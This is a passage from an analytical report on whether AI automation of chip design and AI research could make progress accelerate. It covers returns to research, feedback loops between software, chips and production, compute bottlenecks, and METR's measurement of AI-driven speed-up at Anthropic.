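Forethought cites a much lower estimate from Epoch AI, that present chip technology can improve about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. Closing the 15,000-fold gap between the two figures would require a different kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to operations that cannot be undone. Forethought leaves open whether reversible computing will work.

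These figures all measure operations per joule. Computation per dollar could keep improving after efficiency stops improving, if factories or electricity become cheaper. The speed of a single AI researcher has separate limits, because some steps of thought must happen in sequence and signals take time to cross a chip. But heat now limits how much computation a chip can do, so efficiency is a reasonable guide to how much conventional designs can improve.

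### How limits end the acceleration

How long the acceleration can last depends on how many doublings are left and how short the doubling time can get. The table compares a steady doubling every 24 months with the pace set by AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. As before, each doubling takes 15% more thought than the last.

| Course of progress | 200-fold gain | Three-million-fold gain |
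|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 24 months | 15 years | 43 years |
| AI researchers, with 9.6 months of waiting per doubling | 9 years | 20 years |
| AI researchers, with no waiting | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |

The last fourteen doublings take only about a month without waiting, so the physical limit hardly affects the time needed. With 9.6 months of waiting per doubling, they take more than eleven years. When chips will reach a given performance depends far more on the length of the wait than on whether the thinking is ten or a thousand times as fast.

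These times are optimistic because they assume that research stays productive all the way to the limit. In fact r has to fall as chips approach it, since at the limit no amount of further research helps. One simple formula for this is

r = r₀(1 − A/L)

where A is the present performance, L is the limit and r₀ is the value far below it. With r₀ = 5, r is still 2.5 when chips have reached half the limit, and it drops to 1 only at 80%. In that case the acceleration would last almost to the end. Technologies may also slow down earlier. If r instead fell by the same amount with each doubling, from 5 now to 0 after a 200-fold gain, it would reach 1 after about six doublings, leaving a further threefold gain that would come ever more slowly.

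The newest nodes suggest that the returns to shrinking transistors have already fallen a long way. A new node once doubled the number of transistors in the same area, but A14 will fit only about 20% more than the 2-nanometre node and run 10% to 15% faster for the same power. At three years per node, density would grow about 6% a year and take more than eleven years to double. If research effort is still growing at the 6.8% a year that Bloom and colleagues found, r for density alone is about 0.9. If it is growing at the 4% to 5% that Davidson reported for TSMC, r is between 1.2 and 1.5.

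A single node is weak evidence, and AI chips overall have improved much faster than transistor density. But if shrinking transistors now contributes so little, a high r for AI chips depends on further gains from specialised design.

A new kind of chip could raise r again, as the change from vacuum tubes to transistors did. But it would need new materials, machines and factories, and faster thinking shortens these parts of the process least. If AI researchers used up the 200-fold gain in nine years, and a new technology took at least as long as an ordinary TSMC node, which takes five to seven years, they would have to start on it within the first few years to avoid a gap in progress.

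## Chips, software and chip production combined

Better software, like better chips, lets AI developers train a more capable system and run more copies of it. Researchers therefore often measure progress by "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, and that each thousandfold increase has produced a jump in capability like the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to its successor, GPT-3.

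Better software also adds to the supply of AI researchers, so chip research could speed up before any better chip arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software progress alone halves the computation needed to train a system of given ability about every 4.5 months. If the supply of AI research labour doubled at that pace, software progress would multiply it about 40-fold in two years. Chip progress, at Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, would multiply it by 2.3 over the same period.

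### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training methods, data and ways to use a trained model. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

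| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | months to fit new technology into factories, then about a year to replace the stock of chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and this takes much less than three months. The estimate of one year to replace the stock of chips is rough. It is based on Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which had been doubling every twelve months. At that rate, a year's output equals everything made before. Fitting new technology into factories within months is realistic for a new design on an existing manufacturing process, but not for a new node, which takes TSMC five to seven years.

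Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research requires physical experiments and depends on specialists at other companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

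### Why the returns add up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and let g be the growth rate of their research effort. By the definition of r, software then improves at r₁g and chips at r₂g. The amount of AI research that a company can run is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and the growth rates of two multiplied quantities add. Research capacity therefore grows at

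r₁g + r₂g = (r₁ + r₂)g

If r₁ + r₂ is above 1, each increase in research capacity leads to a larger one, so growth accelerates. Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can therefore accelerate together, as when r is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips, which adds up to 1.2.

For production, r is about 1 if robot designs stay the same, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Better robot designs raise r, and scarcer raw materials lower it. Davidson and colleagues observe that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

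They give software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90% chance. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would accelerate alone would already be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Their figures are lower because some risks would weaken all three loops at once, such as extra intelligence helping little with research. They give chip technology only 65%, although they estimate its r at around 4, so they evidently think there is a substantial chance that the historical figure is misleading. All these odds are very rough by their own account and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

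The sum of the r values also leaves out delays. For the first year or more, until new chips are running, software progress would have to accelerate largely without gains from hardware.

### Returns to software research

r is much closer to 1 for software than for chips. Epoch AI's estimates, which Davidson and colleagues collect, range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.4 for image recognition. These figures count only savings in computation. Davidson and Thomas Houlden raised the estimate because new software also lets AI do things it couldn't do before, and lowered it because computing power for experiments is limited. They arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

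Newer estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues rely on the same forum post that included the warning against using the economists' equation far outside observed conditions. The post's central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

Estimates of r have several biases that are hard to remove. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains credited to software may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If chips stopped improving, r might therefore be lower than the record suggests. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, which could make the true r higher. The forum post's count of researchers is also crude because it used the number of people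 who had published in each field.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI systems did all the work. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and they set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages for the three fields. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

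That λ is doubtful because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the gain below twofold. The table shows the calculation with other values.

| r | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 0.76 times as long | 9 | 17 months |
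| 1.39 | 1 | 0.82 times | 12 | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.91 times | 24 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 times | 20 | 37 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.94 times | 40 | 72 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 times | never | never |

Forty doublings are a trillionfold improvement, the most that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think is possible in software. Returns would fall well before that point, so in the fifth row progress would probably never become ten times as fast. An r slightly above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate in the equation, but in practice the acceleration may be small.

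At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks. A training run takes three months, so most of the gains would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go.

These times may also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in pace when AI systems first take over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. AI systems on a research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens to do what might take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Even if much of their work were duplicated, a workforce of that size should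 make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months.

Davidson's own forecast is more moderate than the first row. In March 2025 he thought AI would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress as many as ten, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

### More researchers or more capable ones

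Using a single r for all software progress assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do per unit of computation on tasks they can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all.

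Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up research. Without efficiency gains, greater capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the 0.86 growth rate of AI companies' staff, both continuously compounded. This gives an r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, r is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli also drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Software progress accelerated in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80%.

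Tadepalli warns that the share of draws that accelerate is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen, so the 49% does not necessarily support Davidson's 50%. The draws are more informative about how much the result depends on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth with the slowest progress accelerated, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

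Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed. Better chips, or more of them, would add AI researchers just as efficiency gains do, so the chip loops would make it easier to meet the condition that is most likely to fail.

### Whether experiments would stall software

The same fixed stock of chips raises a second problem, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study whether thought can replace that computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

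The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on thought's share of the inputs; with a share of one half, r would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if new ideas become easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

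The estimate of σ comes from how much computation and labor four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) used between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If companies respond by buying far more computation per employee, computation and labor are good substitutes. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

But the largest models also grew, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate, measuring computing power by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable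 from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought without extra experiments achieves nothing.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. The second estimate therefore concerns a quantity that never varies in the data, and they acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

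The first estimate uses better data but has a different flaw. Accounting for the size of training runs changed it completely, which should not have happened if the estimate described research correctly.

Chan and colleagues reviewed the dispute a year later and called the evidence mixed. They point out that researchers already use very small models to predict the behaviour of large ones, and that AI researchers might get better at this. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-time improvement in these predictions would not remove the bottleneck. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model can run a thousand times as many, but if σ is near zero, progress will again stop accelerating once the company has used that gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the predictions would have to keep improving too. More efficient algorithms alone would not help,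 because they enlarge the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion.

An experiment could settle more than further argument about these 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power they give research teams. More cheaply, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

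If experiments turn out to be the constraint, chips matter more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and progress picks up again only when more and better chips arrive. In their "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology never accelerate by themselves, and growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while robots expand production. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and leads to technology that shortens the delays in chip-making.

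### A network of research sectors

The sum of r values assumes that AI does all the research in every loop. The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues also covers partial automation and the rest of the economy.

The model divides research into sectors. Each follows the economists' equation, with research getting harder at its own rate. Progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Better chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. Research also raises economic output, which pays for further research.

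Cunningham and colleagues' condition for explosive growth covers every technology or stock that builds up over time, such as software efficiency and the supply of chips. For each pair, their method uses the percentage by which the yearly addition to the first would rise if the second were 1% higher. These percentages form a square matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth, including through indirect paths. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

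The matrix gives a simple result if AI research capacity is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and the money invested in chips. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of software and chip research that AI does, and a₃ its share in producing the economy's output. The eigenvalue is above 1 whenever

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃ > 1

The last term has an r of 1 because investment doubles when output doubles. If research is fully automated and there is no economic loop, this reduces to the earlier rule that the r values add.

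Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity, meaning infinite values at a finite date, within six years. The simplified condition shows how such a small share elsewhere can matter. The table assumes that AI does all software research, 5% of chip research and 5% of other production. Its figures illustrate the condition and do not come from the simulation.

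| r for software | Software alone | With 5% elsewhere, r for chips = 5 | With 5% elsewhere, r for chips = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

Returns to chip research are so high that automating 5% of it adds as much as raising the r of software by 0.25. In the middle row, that is enough to turn a fading loop into an accelerating one. Even if the r of software is 0.4, the bottom of its range, automating 11% of chip research would bring the total to 1.

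### What the six-year result depends on

In the simplified condition, the result is most sensitive to software. If AI did half of software research instead of all of it, an r of 1.2 would contribute only 0.6, and the total would be 0.9 with AI doing 5% of the research elsewhere. Growth would be faster than without AI, but it would not keep accelerating. If r for software were 0.4, growth would not keep accelerating even if AI did all software research, unless AI also did more than 5% of the research elsewhere.

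The condition also assumes that the contribution of the automated 5% can grow without limit, which is wrong if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. With a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive AI doing 5% of chip research would make chip research as a whole only about 5% faster. After that one-time gain, the people doing the other 95% would set the pace. The chip loop would then drop out of the sum, and whether growth accelerated would depend on software alone.

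Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Going by Tadepalli's figures, the share of AI research that only people can do would have to shrink by almost 30% a year. Tadepalli estimates that software progress is shrinking it by nearly 70% a year.

That estimate comes from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks how long a task can take people before AI systems' success rate falls to 50%, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and calculates that with each doubling, AI systems take over 60% of the work that people still do. The 60% figure assumes that long research tasks are distributed like the 96 tasks on which METR timed people. Research that takes a person years may not follow the same pattern, and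 much of chip research is unlike any software task.

The speed of automation also explains most of the difference between this model and Jones and Tonetti's slower case, in which the economy still grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. That case assumes machines keep replacing human work across the whole economy at their past pace, while the six-year result starts from fully automated software research. AI has not reached that point, so the six years should not be counted from today.

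### A loop that is still too weak

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, before full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Their calculation starts from software efficiency and research inputs, which both roughly triple each year. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, so that software efficiency could triple again without more people or chips. Productivity would have to rise about 15% per point. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that it actually rises about 9% per point, so seven points raise it by a factor of only 1.9.

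On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If it stayed there, software progress would eventually level off at about two and a half times the pace that growth in staff and computing power alone could sustain. But the 9% is rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. They also stress that the calculation is very rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI systems for research, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

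Even a self-sustaining loop of software improvement would not necessarily speed up progress in chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check at once, such as making a program run faster. Software research could then accelerate while the doubling time of chips changed little.

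## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

AI systems already do part of the work in chip design and AI research. Their effect hardly shows yet in the chips on sale, because engineers developed the manufacturing processes for those chips before AI could do much engineering. The evidence of AI's effect on chips therefore comes from individual design steps. In AI research, a few groups have tried to measure the pace of progress itself.

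### Layouts and whole processors

AI has been used longest in layout, the step of deciding where on the silicon each block of circuitry goes. Google has used AlphaChip for this in three generations of its TPU chips, all of which went into production. AlphaChip places the blocks one after another on a grid, and does in hours what takes people weeks or months, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. The Decoder reports that it placed 10 blocks on the TPU v5e using 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks on the next generation using 6.2% less.

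Less wire saves power and lets signals arrive sooner, but the gain is modest. Even if 6.2% less wire meant 6.2% more performance per dollar, the gain would equal less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. The time saved may matter more. If layout took two months of a 24-month generation and AlphaChip cut that to a day, a generation would take about 22 months, as long as no other step caused a delay.

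Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older layout software. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and got worse results than people using standard tools, according to The Register (2023). The team also learned that Google had started AlphaChip from an arrangement made with commercial software, and found in experiments that starting this way significantly improves the results. Google DeepMind rejected the criticism in a paper, Data Center Dynamics reports, and has released a trained version of AlphaChip for others to use. But Google did not supply benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Two of the critics had data in which many other tools did better than AlphaChip.

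The historical trend in doubling time already includes the help of automatic layout tools, so AlphaChip's effect on it should be judged against other software rather than against layout by hand. If the critics are right, AlphaChip adds little to the trend.

In 2026 AI agents began to design whole processors. The startup Verkor.io gave its system, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification and got a complete layout 12 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares this with the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip takes, though a commercial chip is far more complex. Verkor's processor would perform about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011, according to daily.dev. Verkor had not manufactured the processor and had tested it only in simulation. Its clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz assumes an academic model of a manufacturing process.

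Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and their partners had an earlier, simpler design manufactured. They used AI to design the processor in five hours and ran Linux on the finished chip. Halfacree reports in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* that it performed like Intel's i486, a chip from about thirty years before. Hsu (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to go from a written description to a layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes, on a single workstation and with a subscription that costs at most $200 a month.

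Verkor's agent still depended on people to specify precisely what they wanted. When the specification left out one performance requirement, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branching instructions much more slowly. The agent also used many tens of billions of tokens. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a day of human research, even ten billion tokens would equal eighty years of one person's work. An engineer should need much less time than that to design a simple processor, so the rate looks far too optimistic for chip design, at least with the agents of early 2026.

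### Trials, code counts and surveys

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is to give them real tasks and choose at random which ones they may do with AI. METR did this with models from early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower. In February 2026, METR reported that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial was becoming unreliable.

AI's effect has become harder to measure because developers now expect it to help so much that they avoid working without it. Some left out tasks on which they expected a large gain, because random assignment might have required them to do those tasks without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any single task was no longer a useful measure. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Only a minority of tasks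 and developers were missing, but the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI. In its February 2026 update, METR judged that its new estimate was probably a lower bound.

Anthropic tracks how much code its engineers merge into its software. The amount per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

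METR gave possible reasons for the overstatement in a July 2026 note. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code they would never have written before, which is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. Some researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to their research, because working with the agents is fun.

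Suppose AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, so the eightfold increase is really fourfold. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and everything else takes as long as before, the same work now takes 70% as long. Eight times the code then means a productivity gain of about 1.4-fold. The true gain could be larger, since the models also help with planning, reading and analysis.

In surveys, people have to make this calculation in their heads. In a May 2026 survey, METR tried to separate "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, from "value", as the person's team or leadership would judge it. Speed can overstate value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. It can also understate value because it misses the benefit when AI makes a more valuable task possible.

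In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people estimate their own speed-up poorly.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a related doubt about a reported fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its author would rather hear from a few employees who understand exactly what each notion of speed-up means than from a representative sample. The author also thought a real fourfold gain would bring much more capable AI far closer.

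### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for how much faster researchers work would overstate how much faster AI improves. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, which grows at its own pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic (described below), quantifies both points in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In Cotra's simple model, software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power grows only as it did before, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speed-up. Overall progress speeds up even less, because the contribution from larger training runs does not change.

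The table shows this calculation with software supplying either half or two-thirds of the progress before AI helped.

| Researchers work | Software improves | Overall progress, software half of the old pace | Overall progress, software two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |

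A fourfold gain for researchers would therefore still leave overall progress below twice its old pace. That fits Anthropic's statement that Mythos sped up its research and development by "well short of" a factor of two, although it does not show that the fourfold figure was right. METR guessed in its July note that overall research would reach twice its old pace when researchers work about 3.5 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's square root. Cotra's requirement is higher partly because she treats training computation as a separate input.

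The square root applies only if extra thought can always replace some experiments. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the gains level off sooner and the last row of the table is too high.

The figures also describe only the start of a speed-up. Cotra points out that research keeps getting harder while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold overall progress at twice its old pace.

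### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

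The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks from Epoch AI's. Todd could not get a clear account of the difference, but guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

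When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case Anthropic's progress has sped up by less than the headline figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration. On a simple reading, a pace of 2.0 consists of 1.0 from the old causes, 0.8 from AI assistance and 0.2 from other new causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation, though it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration in the next year.

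Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help to separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. METR also stresses that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

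Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

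Cotra works backwards from a doubled pace and estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that some staff report informally. She compares the effect to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring more people, however many.

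Cotra's comparison bears closely on whether progress follows calendar time or researcher time. If progress followed the calendar, it would not have sped up at all, and if it followed researcher time alone, it would be about ten times as fast. A twofold gain is much closer to no speedup, as one would expect if experiments and computing power hold researchers back. But this isn't an independent test, because Cotra obtained the tenfold figure by assuming how much experiments matter, and only the self-reports support it from outside her model.

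All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A large gain on benchmarks may therefore bring a smaller gain in research.

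### Whether doubling times have shortened

METR first estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can do, measured in human working time, had doubled every seven months since 2019. Its newer estimate, which covers the period since 2023, is a doubling every 131 days.

Understanding AI lists the task lengths for some leading models, and the release dates give the doubling time between them.

| Period | Task length | Doublings | Doubling time |
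|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 3.3 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 2.2 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 2 | 3.0 months |

The doubling time in this table shrinks at every step, but a few rounded figures cannot show how quickly. METR has also published a figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Using that instead of 3 hours changes the last two doubling times to 4.5 and 2.5 months. Part of the difference between the two GPT-5 figures may come from METR's switch in January 2026 to a larger set of tasks, for which it re-estimated 14 models. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, which are wide.

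In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. AI agents did most of their work in AI companies after that date. By May 2026, METR was warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the measure is weakest in the period that matters most here.

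The length of tasks that AI systems can complete could also grow faster than exponentially without any help from AI researchers. As Todd describes it, a system that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also be able to manage tasks lasting months, so later doublings may need less new ability than earlier ones. Doubling times on this measure could therefore shorten even if research did not speed up.

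The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without a reasoning step, and by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Both trends are linear. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling software efficiency adds 7 points. By that estimate, 6 points a year corresponds roughly to effective compute doubling every 8.8 months, and 14 points a year to doubling every 3.8 months.

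Most other measures also show progress speeding up around then. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

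Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may be the start of a second acceleration. It scored 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, while the trend line stood at 168. Rising 14 points a year, the line would not have reached 174 until April 2027, about five months later. Epoch AI expected 90% of new records at that date to fall between 164.5 and 174, so the score is almost exactly at the top of that range.

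The apparent pace of recent progress depends on the starting point. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at about 15 points a year, close to the trend. From June to November, it rose at more than 27 points a year. Part of that faster rise was a return to the trend, because the record had fallen slightly behind it over the summer. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in the autumn, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but that the November score is a single data point.

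### AI researchers or other causes

AI researchers probably did not cause the acceleration of 2024. Human researchers developed the reasoning models, and in METR's trial even the models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Reasoning models rely on a stage of training that rewards the model for correct answers to problems. Companies spent little on this stage at first, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total computing power. The gains from doing so must slow once the stage takes up a large part of the budget.

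The acceleration since late 2025 is harder to attribute to computing power. The AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth at that rate still contributes a large share of progress, but it does not explain why progress would speed up. However, these figures cover the whole industry, and Anthropic's computing power may have grown at a different rate. METR's finding that training computation is not the cause also rests on internal data.

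The speedup may have come from better methods that people invented without much help from AI. Progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, making the later pace look faster. METR lists both possibilities among the ways it could be wrong. Comparing companies would help, because if AI assistance is the main cause, the companies that use it most should speed up most, after adjusting for differences in spending and staff.

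### What each position predicts

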